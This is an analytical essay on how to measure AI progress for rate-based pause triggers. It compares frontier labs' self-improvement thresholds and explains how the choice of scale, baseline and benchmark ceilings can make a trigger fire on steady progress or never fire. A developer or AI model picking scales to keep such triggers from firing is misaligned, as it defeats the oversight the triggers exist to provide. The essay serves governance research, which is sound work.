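# Choosing the progress metric for a rate-based AI pause trigger

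## What a rate-based pause trigger is and what it has to measure

A rate-based pause trigger is a rule under which AI developers halt or slow their work when AI progress runs faster, by a stated factor, than it did in some reference period. It belongs with the other thresholds in frontier AI safety policies, in which the companies building the most capable models set out in advance what would make them add safeguards, hold a model back or stop. A rate trigger can fire at any level of ability, whereas a level trigger fires when a model reaches a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, however long the field took to get there.

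The baseline rate is the speed of progress in the reference period. If models gained ten points a year on some test in that period and gain twenty a year now, progress has accelerated, and the slope ratio (the later rate divided by the baseline rate) is two. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare models built years apart. The ratio is easy to calculate, and nearly all the difficulty is in working out what the points stand for.

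### Why anyone would pause on speed

The worry starts with AI that helps build AI. Better models speed up research, which yields better models. People in the field call the strong form of this loop recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), dated a drastic speed-up to roughly that summer and attributed it mainly to AI's growing role in building its successors.

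Faster progress becomes a danger when the work that makes models safe can't speed up with it. Tom Davidson (2025) writes in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* that a company has to rerun its safety tests more often, outside overseers get less time to judge important decisions, and an employee who sees the company break its own rules may not raise the alarm in time. He adds that as long as progress depends on more chips, each company has to wait for hardware and money, and can rule out a secret sprint by a rival from the rough size of the rival's computing stock. If progress comes from better software alone, companies don't have to wait, and their rivals can't judge their pace this way. Samuel Hammond, whom the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, similarly observes that the slowness of human work used to leave a gap between one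 model release and the next, in which researchers could probe the new model and everyone else could harden their systems.

The obvious objection to a rate trigger is that it ignores the level of ability, and fast progress at a low level hurts nobody. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the risks of strong ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Davidson's argument partly answers the objection, because he doesn't expect weak AI to speed up progress much. He estimates that tripling the pace would probably take systems that can automate more than three quarters of the tasks in AI research. If so, a high rate is indirect evidence of a high level, provided that AI caused the speed-up. A burst of spending on chips could also double the pace, even with models that can't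 do any research, so both Davidson and Anthropic combine their speed condition with one about what caused the speed-up.

### The published wordings

The most detailed company text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July. Its threshold for automated AI research can be met in either of two ways. The first is a level of capability, at which models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a rate, which is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress in aggregate AI capabilities to double in speed, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration. Progress must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it saw without such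 help over at least three model generations. "Double" means that one year brings as much progress as two baseline years would.

Anthropic revised the threshold several times before arriving at this text. In March 2025 the threshold concerned the rate of "effective scaling", the growth of training computation after adjusting for better algorithms. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. That could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged the ambiguity on its policy page in April and chose the first reading. In July it excluded cases where overall progress holds steady or slows but would have been far slower without AI tools, reasoning that the steady trend might simply continue. In the policy's change log, the company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult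 to operationalize".

Crossing this rate-based threshold mostly commits Anthropic to work rather than to a pause. It has to complete ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical development activity and use AI to search them for threats, assess its models' behaviour systematically, get better at breaking its own safeguards, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can already make a strong argument for safety, and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. In other cases, the company would "strongly consider" a pause but keeps the decision to itself.

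Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets a "critical" level for AI self-improvement. This level is reached when AI produces a generational improvement in models in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" at a critical level until strong safeguards were in place. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted this pledge in an August 2026 letter to the company, which Mowshowitz reprints. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had invoked the critical threshold for its Astra model days earlier, and had locked the model down and taken extra precautions, but had no interest in an extended pause. OpenAI also has a critical level for cyberattacks, so this doesn't prove that the self-improvement threshold was met.

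Google DeepMind has the loosest wording. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets the threshold where the use of AI in development pushes progress substantially above historical rates. The company's response is tighter security around model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a safety review before deployment. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) worked from these editions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks. They argue that one shared floor, based on the observed rate of progress, can cover all three companies' language. They propose quantifying AI progress, determining a baseline trend, and checking whether a model breaks it.

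Davidson's proposal, which he calls a rough research note, predates the current Anthropic text and is much closer to a true pause trigger. He is concerned about AI that triples the pace of a company's software progress. He sets the alarm earlier, at a doubling, when a company makes three years' worth of software progress (at the 2020–23 pace) in 18 months or less and AI is plausibly the reason. He measures progress mainly by the computation a company needs to train a model of a given ability. If that requirement used to halve every year, three years' worth of progress would cut it eightfold, and the alarm would sound if that cut took 18 months or less. At the danger level, each halving would take four months and the full cut would take a year.

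Davidson asks for three years' worth of progress, so that a lucky streak won't set off the trigger, and for a new measurement every two months. Where AI is highly likely to be the cause, luck is a weaker explanation, so he would accept one year's worth in six months. Once the trigger is met, the company pauses unless it already has strong protections, including security that would stop a state from stealing its models and an outside body that approves high-stakes decisions. If it can't tell whether AI is the cause, it pauses at least temporarily to find out. Progress might jump from its normal rate to triple that rate so suddenly that no one observes a doubling in time to act, so he also proposes a backup level trigger, which tests whether AI can carry out many AI research tasks on its own.

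### A rate of what

None of the three companies gives "progress" a unit. Anthropic refers to "aggregate capabilities" and uses a doubling of effective compute (training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) only as an example. OpenAI refers to a generational improvement, but OpenAI decides what counts as a generation. Google DeepMind says only "progress". Davidson comes closest to a unit, because anyone with the data can count how many times a computing requirement has halved. But someone still has to establish that the model trained with less computation is as capable as the one trained with more, which takes a measure of ability. He also wants the count to include gains from better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which would have to be converted into equivalent savings in training computation.

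The unit used to measure progress can change whether a rate-based trigger fires. Suppose the longest task an AI system can finish grows from one hour to two, then four, then eight, in successive years. The annual gain in hours doubles each year, but the pace is constant if progress is measured in doublings.

A usable trigger depends on five choices. The first two are the quantity to track and the scale on which to express it, such as hours or doublings. The third is the baseline, which is the reference period, or the imagined world without AI help, that supplies the normal speed. The fourth is the window, the stretch of time or progress over which the fast pace must hold. The fifth is the threshold factor, the slope ratio at which the rule fires.

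| Rule | Quantity | Scale | Baseline | Window | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Aggregate AI capabilities | Not stated | Expected rate without significant AI help, and fastest extended rate seen without it | One year's progress against two; may rest on expectation | 2 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Generational model improvement | Not stated | 2024 | Several months | 5 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress | Not stated | Historical rates | Not stated | "Substantially" |
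| Davidson, March 2025 | Software progress | Halvings of training computation, extended to other software gains | 2020–23 | Three years' worth in 18 months or less | 2 |

The factors in the last column aren't directly comparable because they multiply different baselines. Five times the 2024 pace could be more or less than five times the 2020–23 pace, depending on how the pace changed between the two periods and on the scale used to measure it. The window and the factor also trade off against each other. A short window detects a real acceleration early but also picks up flukes, while a long one may confirm the acceleration only after the models it produced are in use.

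Anthropic's own threshold, a twofold acceleration, was tested in this way in the autumn of 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The evaluator METR, which had access to a private version, wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's public findings with the July policy, which was still the latest version in November, and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A different baseline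 or scale could easily change such a ratio by more than the 0.03 between 1.97 and 2.

Then, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on observations of current ones. A rule might allow for expectation because, as Zinner explains, the research behind faster progress is already over by the time a benchmark trend shows it. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because it hasn't published how much acceleration it expects, from which models, or when.

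### The letter that asked for a speed limit

Until the summer of 2026, the missing unit was mainly a drafting problem for the companies and the few people who read their policies. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's understanding or control, that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and that they have no means of slowing down together. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz reprints its full text in *Frontier Lab Employee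 Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

A limit on the rate of AI progress can't be followed or enforced without a way to measure that rate, and the signatories named none. One commentator in Mowshowitz's August round-up preferred a speed limit to a pause but admitted having "no idea" how to measure it. In the same discussion, Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, explained that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than the current one. That is a request for a particular rate, and it has a definite meaning only if both paces can be measured on the same scale.

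In September, Amodei called for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) instead proposed legal speed limits, in the form of waiting periods, to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait before it used a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days under the proposed law and 14 days under the version Anthropic has adopted for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Elapsed time is easy to measure, but someone still has to decide which models are "significantly more capable", so a measure of capability is still needed, though for a narrower purpose.

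On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He also released some of OpenAI's internal figures as a first step towards a shared basis for pacing AI development. Tenobrus of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), wasn't sure that perplexity is quite the right metric for that purpose, but thought it much better than counting computation, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. Anthropic plans to have a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

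## When a growth rate depends on the scale and when it does not

The claim that AI progress has doubled in speed depends partly on what AI systems did and partly on the scale used to measure it. Some kinds of scale can support such a claim and others can't. The standard account of the difference comes from Stevens (1946), who was responding to a long dispute about measuring human sensations such as loudness. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether this was possible and ended about as divided as it began. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* replied that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry.

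### What each kind of scale allows

An ordinal scale records only order. On the scale of mineral hardness, harder minerals get higher numbers, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. On an interval scale, equal differences also mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. Celsius is an interval scale, and multiplying every reading by 1.8 and adding 32 converts it to Fahrenheit without losing information. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so its values can be converted only by multiplying by a constant, as when converting feet to inches.

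According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), Stevens's working principle was to allow only statistics that come out the same on every legitimate version of a scale. By that principle, an ordinal scale can show that this year's best model beats last year's, but not by how much, so it gives no rate to compare with a baseline. Counting how often the record is broken doesn't help, because the count depends on how a company divides up its releases. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) imagines a company holding back a much stronger model. Releasing it in one go would raise the count by one, while releasing a hundred small upgrades on the way there would make the same advance look like an unprecedented burst.

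On an interval scale, the ratio of two slopes stays the same after any change of unit or zero, but percentage growth and doubling times need a true zero. For example, warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the Celsius reading but raises the Fahrenheit reading by only 36%, from 50 to 68.

Hours are a ratio scale with a true zero, so progress measured in hours can legitimately be counted either as hours gained or as doublings. Someone who has found a ratio scale for AI progress therefore still has to decide which of the two the trigger should use.

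According to Stevens, a scale that would still serve its purpose with all its values squared or cubed isn't even an interval scale. This is a problem for most AI benchmarks, because people mainly use them to rank models, and squaring the scores doesn't change the ranking. Narens (1981) adds that assuming a scale type means making an empirical assumption about the thing measured. Treating a capability score as an interval scale is therefore a claim about AI that could be false.

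### How a bent scale creates acceleration

Suppose *A* is a model's capability on one scale and *B* is the same capability on another, with *B* = *g*(*A*). The function *g* always rises, so better models still get higher numbers. Write *A*′ for the speed of progress on the first scale and *A*″ for its acceleration. Differentiating once and then again gives

*B*′ = *g*′(*A*) · *A*′

*B*″ = *g*″(*A*) · (*A*′)² + *g*′(*A*) · *A*″

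The last term is the original acceleration multiplied by a positive number, so it keeps its sign. If *g* is a straight line, the term with *g*″ is zero, and acceleration has the same sign on both scales. If *g* curves over some range and *A* rises at a constant rate through that range, *A*″ is zero there but *B*″ is not. So only linear rescalings always preserve the sign of acceleration, and these are exactly the rescalings that an interval scale permits.

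The logarithm is the most commonly used nonlinear change of scale. With *g* = log, the second equation becomes *B*″ = *A*″/*A* − (*A*′/*A*)². For exponential growth the two terms cancel, so an exponential looks straight on a logarithmic axis.

The bend term also contains the square of the speed, so doubling the pace of progress quadruples the term. A mildly warped scale might cause little error while AI progress is slow but considerable error when it is fast, which is when people would consult the trigger.

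Scientists often treat ordinal scales as if they had equal steps, without much harm. Stevens conceded that this "illegal" practice often leads to fruitful results. Lewis explains that common statistical methods tolerate a fair amount of warping, and that people often conclude only that one group scored higher than another. Neither reason applies to claims about acceleration, because they depend on how a curve bends, and rescaling can change that.

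### Four, sixteen, sixty-four

Suppose an AI agent fails one task in 4, then one in 16 a year later, and one in 64 a year after that. The number of tasks per failure rises by 12 in the first year and by 48 in the second, so progress on that scale is four times as fast in the second year. Measured in doublings, progress is constant, because the number doubles twice each year. The success rate rises from 75% to 93.75% to 98.4%, so on that scale progress slows to a quarter of its first-year rate. A rule that triggers a pause at twice the baseline rate would therefore do so only if progress were measured in tasks per failure.

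If the agent's doubling time actually halves after it reaches 16, it doubles four times in the second year instead of twice and ends at 256.

| Scale | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2, steady doubling | Slope ratio | Gain in year 2, doubling time halved | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per failure | 12 | 48 | 4 | 240 | 20 |
| Doublings | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Success rate, in percentage points | 18.75 | 4.7 | 0.25 | 5.9 | 0.31 |

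A twofold rule now fires on two of the three scales, and a fivefold rule like OpenAI's fires on one. Counting in doublings gives a tidy answer only because the example describes the speed-up in doublings. If the example had begun with a sudden change in the success rate, the result in doublings would have looked odd.

People use all of these scales. Toby Ord, of Oxford University's AI governance initiative, points out that engineers routinely measure the mean time between failures, while AI researchers report the share of tasks a system gets right. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) also gives an example from chess. Papers sometimes claim that chess programs are improving only linearly, which is roughly true of their Elo ratings. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, measured in winning odds, so the same programs' odds against a fixed opponent have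 been improving exponentially. Ord finds it unclear which description is better.

### What every scale agrees on

Any increasing *g* preserves the order of the models and the dates on which the best available model reached each level. If it matched one named system in March and a stronger one in May of the next year, the climb took 14 months on every scale.

A slope ratio can also be the same on both scales, provided that progress changes speed suddenly and the scales are smoothly related. Just before the break, the speed on the new scale is *g*′(*A*) times the speed on the original scale. The same factor applies just after the break, because capability has not had time to change, so *g*′(*A*) cancels when one speed is divided by the other.

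"Close enough" turns out to be very close. In the example with the halved doubling time, the true ratio at the break is two, and these are the ratios that an analyst would get by comparing equal stretches of time before and after it:

| Window on each side | Tasks per failure | Doublings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 6 months | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 months | 3.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
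| 1 month | 2.4 | 2 | 1.7 |

With six-month windows, the success rate still shows a slowdown where there was a doubling. With one-month windows, the scales nearly agree, but too few new models usually come out in a month to fit a slope, and a single lucky release could dominate the estimate. The published rules all use windows longer than a month.

The cancellation also fails when the baseline lies well in the past. Today's rate and the 2024 rate, for example, are speeds at different levels of capability. To convert their ratio from the old scale to the new one, we multiply it by *g*′ at today's level and divide by *g*′ at the 2024 level. The ratio therefore changes if the new scale stretches the unit more at one level than at the other.

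This suggests checking any reported speed-up by calculating how much the amount of real progress in one point would have to change across the scale for steady progress to produce the same number. For a fivefold acceleration, one point at the top of the scale would have to represent only a fifth as much real progress as one point at the baseline level, which is hard to believe when the two levels are close together. For a result near the threshold, a small change in the unit can decide whether it reaches the threshold. A change of about 1.5% would have brought METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic up to the threshold of two.

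### Growth that reaches infinity

Ord found another property that survives rescaling in the feedback loop that worries people most, where better AI builds better AI. He starts with the usual model of such a loop, *A*′ = *f*(*A*), in which the speed of progress depends on the current level of capability. If the speed is proportional to the level, capability grows exponentially. If the speed rises more than proportionally, growth is superexponential, which means the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising.

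Some superexponential curves pass every finite level before a fixed date. Ord calls this singular growth. A curve grows this way if the time it needs to rise from its present level to infinity, the integral of d*A*/*f*(*A*), is finite. With *f*(*A*) = *A*² and a starting level of 1, that time is one unit. With *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, it is infinite. Capability then grows as an exponential of an exponential, but it has a finite value on every date.

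Singular growth remains singular on a logarithmic scale, because when a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" if unbounded growth in either implies unbounded growth in the other, and all similar measures put the explosion on the same date. Whether growth is superexponential, however, depends on the scale. In the *A* log *A* case, capability grows superexponentially, its logarithm grows exponentially, and the logarithm of that grows linearly, so three analysts using different scales could reach different conclusions about the same models.

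Measures of the same progress can also differ in whether they go to infinity. When an agent's mean time between failures goes to infinity, its success rate only reaches 100%, which is fairly ordinary on a narrow set of tasks. Ord calls an infinity that comes from the way of measuring a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics. He regards METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete, as somewhat like a mean time between failures.

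The result is elegant but not much use to someone writing a pause rule. It concerns growth as it approaches infinity, and every record of AI progress is finite, so a singular curve and a very fast non-singular one can fit the same data equally well. Ord also doubts that singular growth is easy to get. He calls the time each trip around the feedback loop takes the generation time, and reaching infinity by a fixed date requires infinitely many trips before then. The generation time would have to shrink quickly towards zero, and he thinks there is probably a floor on how short it can get. By default, he expects a very strong feedback loop to produce growth that is superexponential but not singular, which is the kind whose description changes with the scale.

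*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes testing for runaway growth by monitoring an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when capability rises by 1%. A value that stays above one by some margin would suggest a runaway. This elasticity depends on the scale used to measure capability, although the paper states that it is unchanged by any order-preserving rescaling of the losses (error measures) from which capability is calculated. A quantity that grows exponentially has an elasticity of one, but its logarithm rises at a constant speed and so has an elasticity of zero. Even moving the zero of the scale changes the elasticity, because a 1% rise in capability has no definite meaning without a true zero.

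Generation time looks more promising because it is measured in calendar time and needs no capability scale. If developers used to take 12 months to complete the feedback loop and now take six, the loop is running twice as fast. But the measure leaves out how much each cycle achieves, and Ord notes that some feedback loops have no clear generations to count. OpenAI's threshold comes close to using generation time, since it refers to a generational improvement. But it compares that improvement with *equivalent* progress in 2024, and judging whether improvements from different starting levels are equivalent requires a scale with equal steps.

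### Counting in years at the old rate

All the published rules except Google DeepMind's express speed in years of earlier progress. This removes the dependence on a unit to some extent.

The procedure would assign each capability level reached in the baseline period the date on which the best model first reached it. Every later model would then get the date for its level. Rescaling changes the number attached to a level but not the date. If the leading company took two years to get from one model's level to another's, and a rival later covers the same range in six months, the rival has progressed four times as fast, whatever the scale.

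*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a similar device in a mathematical model of AI development. It assigns each capability level the calendar date at which a full-speed reference path reaches it, and uses that date to calculate how much safety knowledge has built up by then. The paper's reference path is an equation covering the model's whole range of capabilities, so every level has a date.

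In practice, the baseline period ends, and any record set later is above the highest level reached during it. The old path has to be extended to give that record a date, and the date depends on the scale. For example, if performance rose from 4 to 16 tasks per failure during a one-year baseline, going from 16 to 64 at the old rate would take four years on a straight line in tasks per failure, one year in doublings, and three months in success rates. In success rates, the old path would reach 100% a month after that, leaving no later dates for further improvement. These times, in years, are the same as the earlier slope ratios of 4, 1 and 0.25.

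So the method works for developers repeating progress that others have already made, such as a company catching up with the leader. It fails at the frontier, where a pause trigger is most needed. Moving the baseline forward every year would keep the extrapolation short, but it would also hide a gradual speed-up. If the pace rises by 30% a year, no year is twice as fast as the one before, although the pace doubles in under three years. A fixed baseline would reveal that doubling but would require a longer extrapolation each year.

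### Whether AI capability has a scale at all

All this assumes that there is a true quantity of capability for the scales to distort. In an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis doubts that anyone has a usable measure of it. He compares two graphs of AI progress, which looks nearly linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's single score for each model, and exponential when measured in time horizons. Lewis thinks that the graphs are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability.

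He argues that a score depends on two links for its meaning, one from the score to the skill that the test measures and the other from that skill to the thing people care about. The order of scores is informative even when both links are weak. For example, whoever does better on a maths test is probably better at maths. But the distances between scores are meaningful only if both links are almost as exact as physical laws. Sprinting roughly meets this standard, since someone who takes twice as long over 100 metres is about half as fast. Football doesn't, even if a player's runs are timed to the hundredth of a second, because footballing ability isn't proportional to running speed and nobody knows what a player twice as good as Zidane would look like.

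*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an earlier post on the same forum, warns against reading speed-ups into typical benchmark charts but is less critical of measures in natural units, such as time horizons or how much faster people work with AI help. Lewis doesn't think natural units solve the problem. The number of words someone knows is a ratio scale, but going from 2,000 words to 3,000 is a different step in language ability from going from 30,000 to 31,000.

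If a quantity doubles every six months, it has grown more in the past seven months than in all of history before them. Anyone who treats such a quantity as capability itself has to accept that the latest few upgrades added more than all earlier progress since the first computers. Lewis, who makes this argument, finds that implausible. He allows that human intuition may be at fault, since it could be roughly logarithmic about ability, as sight and hearing are about light and sound.

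The argument is convincing against precise claims but weaker against claims of large differences. Lewis grants that people can often rank the gaps between levels as well as the levels themselves. The United States is much further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, though nobody can say how many times further. He also grants that AI capability is closer to linear in the Epoch index than in that index raised to the 250th power. So there are limits to how much the scale could bend relative to capability. A reported ratio of 2.1 could easily be an artefact of the scale, but for a ratio of ten between neighbouring levels to be one, the scale would have to bend so sharply that someone should be able to identify the cause.

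Defenders of a rate trigger can also reply that it needs only a stable scale that everybody uses, even if that isn't the true one. Speed limits work this way. A car's braking distance grows roughly with the square of its speed, so danger isn't proportional to kilometres per hour, but the limit still works because drivers and police use the same number. Stevens would have accepted this, since he defined measurement as assigning numbers to represent "facts and conventions" about things. Even temperature involves some choice. One commenter on Lewis's post observes that the step from 10 to 100 kelvin could just as well count as equal to the step from 100 to 1,000, and that physics simply has a settled system.

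Some proposals already call for standardized measurement. Anterola and colleagues want companies to share a measurement procedure as well as a minimum threshold, so that outsiders can compare and audit them. Jafari and colleagues fix their scale by freezing a public set of tests, averaging each model's losses above the lowest achievable level, and defining one unit of capability as a fixed proportional cut in that average. Two people who follow this procedure will get the same number, even if they disagree about the paper's elasticity.

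A convention settles whether the rule has fired, but not whether it fired for a good reason. The comparison with a speed limit makes the rule look better supported than it is, because a long record of crashes connects kilometres per hour with injuries and no such record exists for AI scores. A careless convention can also make the rule misfire in predictable ways. A twofold rule that counts tasks per failure can fire on steady doublings, and one that counts success rates may never fire.

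Whoever writes the rule should at least choose a scale on which progress in the baseline period was a straight line. The rule then fires when progress departs from its old pattern, which people can check without agreeing on what capability is. A short or noisy baseline will look straight on several scales that later diverge, so an evaluator would do well to calculate the ratio on more than one of them before anybody stops work. Lewis would rather watch economic measures, such as what customers will pay for a better model, because people already care about money for its own sake. But he concedes that they lag, which may make them a poor early warning.

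## Benchmark scores with a floor and a ceiling

Most figures that people quote about AI progress are percentages, the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model gets right. A percentage can't grow at a fixed rate for long because it can't exceed 100%. A score that rises ten points a year reaches that limit within a decade, and a score of 5% reaches it after just over four doublings.

Anterola and colleagues, who base their shared threshold on benchmark scores, argue that a benchmark can miss important skills and still be useful, because a trigger needs only the rate at which capabilities change. This is a fair answer to the complaint about missing skills, but a benchmark's floor and ceiling distort the measured rate.

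### Steady progress on an S-curve

A model that is far too weak for a test scores no better than chance, and one that is far too strong scores close to 100%. As Epoch AI explains, scores separate models only in between, and models now pass through that middle stretch quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's capability index, joins the three stages with a smooth S-curve. Its simplest form is

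*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*C* − *D*))

where *p* is the expected score, *C* the model's capability and *D* the test's difficulty in the same units. Statisticians call such a curve a link function, because it links the gap between capability and difficulty to a score. Suppose capability starts three units below the difficulty and rises by exactly one unit a year.

| Year | *C* − *D* | Score (%) | Gain in points |
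|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 4.7 | |
| 1 | −2 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 26.9 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 73.1 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 88.1 | 15.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 95.3 | 7.2 |

A rule that fires when the yearly gain doubles would fire in the second year, even though underlying progress was steady. The slope of this curve, the *g*′ of the earlier conversion formula, is *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.05 at a score of 5% and 0.25 at 50%. Steady progress from 5% to 50% therefore multiplies the speed in points by 5.3, which would trigger even a fivefold rule like OpenAI's.

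Near the ceiling, real acceleration stops showing in the scores. A model that has just gained 23.1 points to reach 73.1% has only 26.9 left, so no speed-up can double its gain. If the true pace doubled at 88.1%, the next score would be 98.2%. The gain would fall from 15.0 points to 10.1, which would look like a slowdown.

### The argument over emergent abilities

AI researchers have already argued at length about whether a metric was making progress look sudden. They were comparing models by size rather than release date, but the mathematics is much the same. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if large models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extending the smaller models' trend would not have predicted it. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion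 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and then the score jumped.

Wei and colleagues themselves suspected that giving credit only for exact answers could hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that models assigned increasing probability to the right answers while their scores were still near chance. But they considered the scoring an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers that could be partly right.

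*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) argues that a sudden jump in a benchmark score can come from the scoring rule. If a model gets each token (a digit or a piece of a word) right with probability *q*, its chance of getting all of an *L*-token answer right is about *q* to the power *L*. For a five-token answer, raising *q* from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90% lifts the exact-match score from 7.8% to 16.8%, 32.8% and 59.0%. The steps in *q* are equal, but the last gain is almost three times the first. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, the jump became a smooth rise. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier review had listed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

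Later work supports this explanation for some jumps but not for all. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that counting wrong tokens is a poor test of arithmetic. If the right sum is 9,724, an answer of 2,724 has one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots scores against training loss, a measure of prediction error, and finds clear tipping points. Berti and colleagues report that these jumps remained under two metrics that give credit for a model's confidence in the right answer.

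Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. Models of the same size fell into two clusters, those that had learned to add longer numbers than they had trained on and those that hadn't, and the clusters remained under a continuous error measure. The chance of success mostly rose gradually with size, but scores could still jump between sizes when only one run was taken at each. By contrast, Sun and Wang, whose study Berti and colleagues review, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks in leaderboard snapshots of 1,186 and 4,569 models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported jumps, but that others also appear in continuous measures and in models' internal workings.

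Exact-match scoring can make a long period of gradual progress look like a sudden jump, but a smoother metric or an average over many models might hide a real jump. An evaluator who keeps the models' raw answers can at least score them both ways.

### Straightening the curve

The usual fix is to convert the score *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the number of successes per failure. On the S-curve above, this recovers *C* − *D*, which rises by one unit every year, so the false alarm disappears. On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator first has to correct for guessing, since a model that picks at random among four options scores 25%.

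Another fix is to track the error rate. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI output on thousands of text-based job tasks. Success rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, which they also express as the failure rate halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. They project success rates of 88–97% for 2030, still short of the ceiling.

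Halvings work well near the ceiling, where they behave almost like log-odds, but they are worse than raw points near the floor. In the S-curve example, the yearly gains are 0.11, 0.27, 0.55, 0.89, 1.17 and 1.33 halvings. The gain more than doubles in both the second and third years, so steady progress would trigger a twofold rule two years in a row.

Log-odds is only as good as the assumed S-curve. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared six models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, gaps between models were 0.98 times as large on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU. They were 1.31 times as large in raw points and 1.98 times as large in logarithms of the score. The near-equal gaps in log-odds are mildly encouraging, but six models are too few to reliably detect a distortion much smaller than 25%. An S-curve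 based on the normal distribution did about as well, with a ratio of 1.04.

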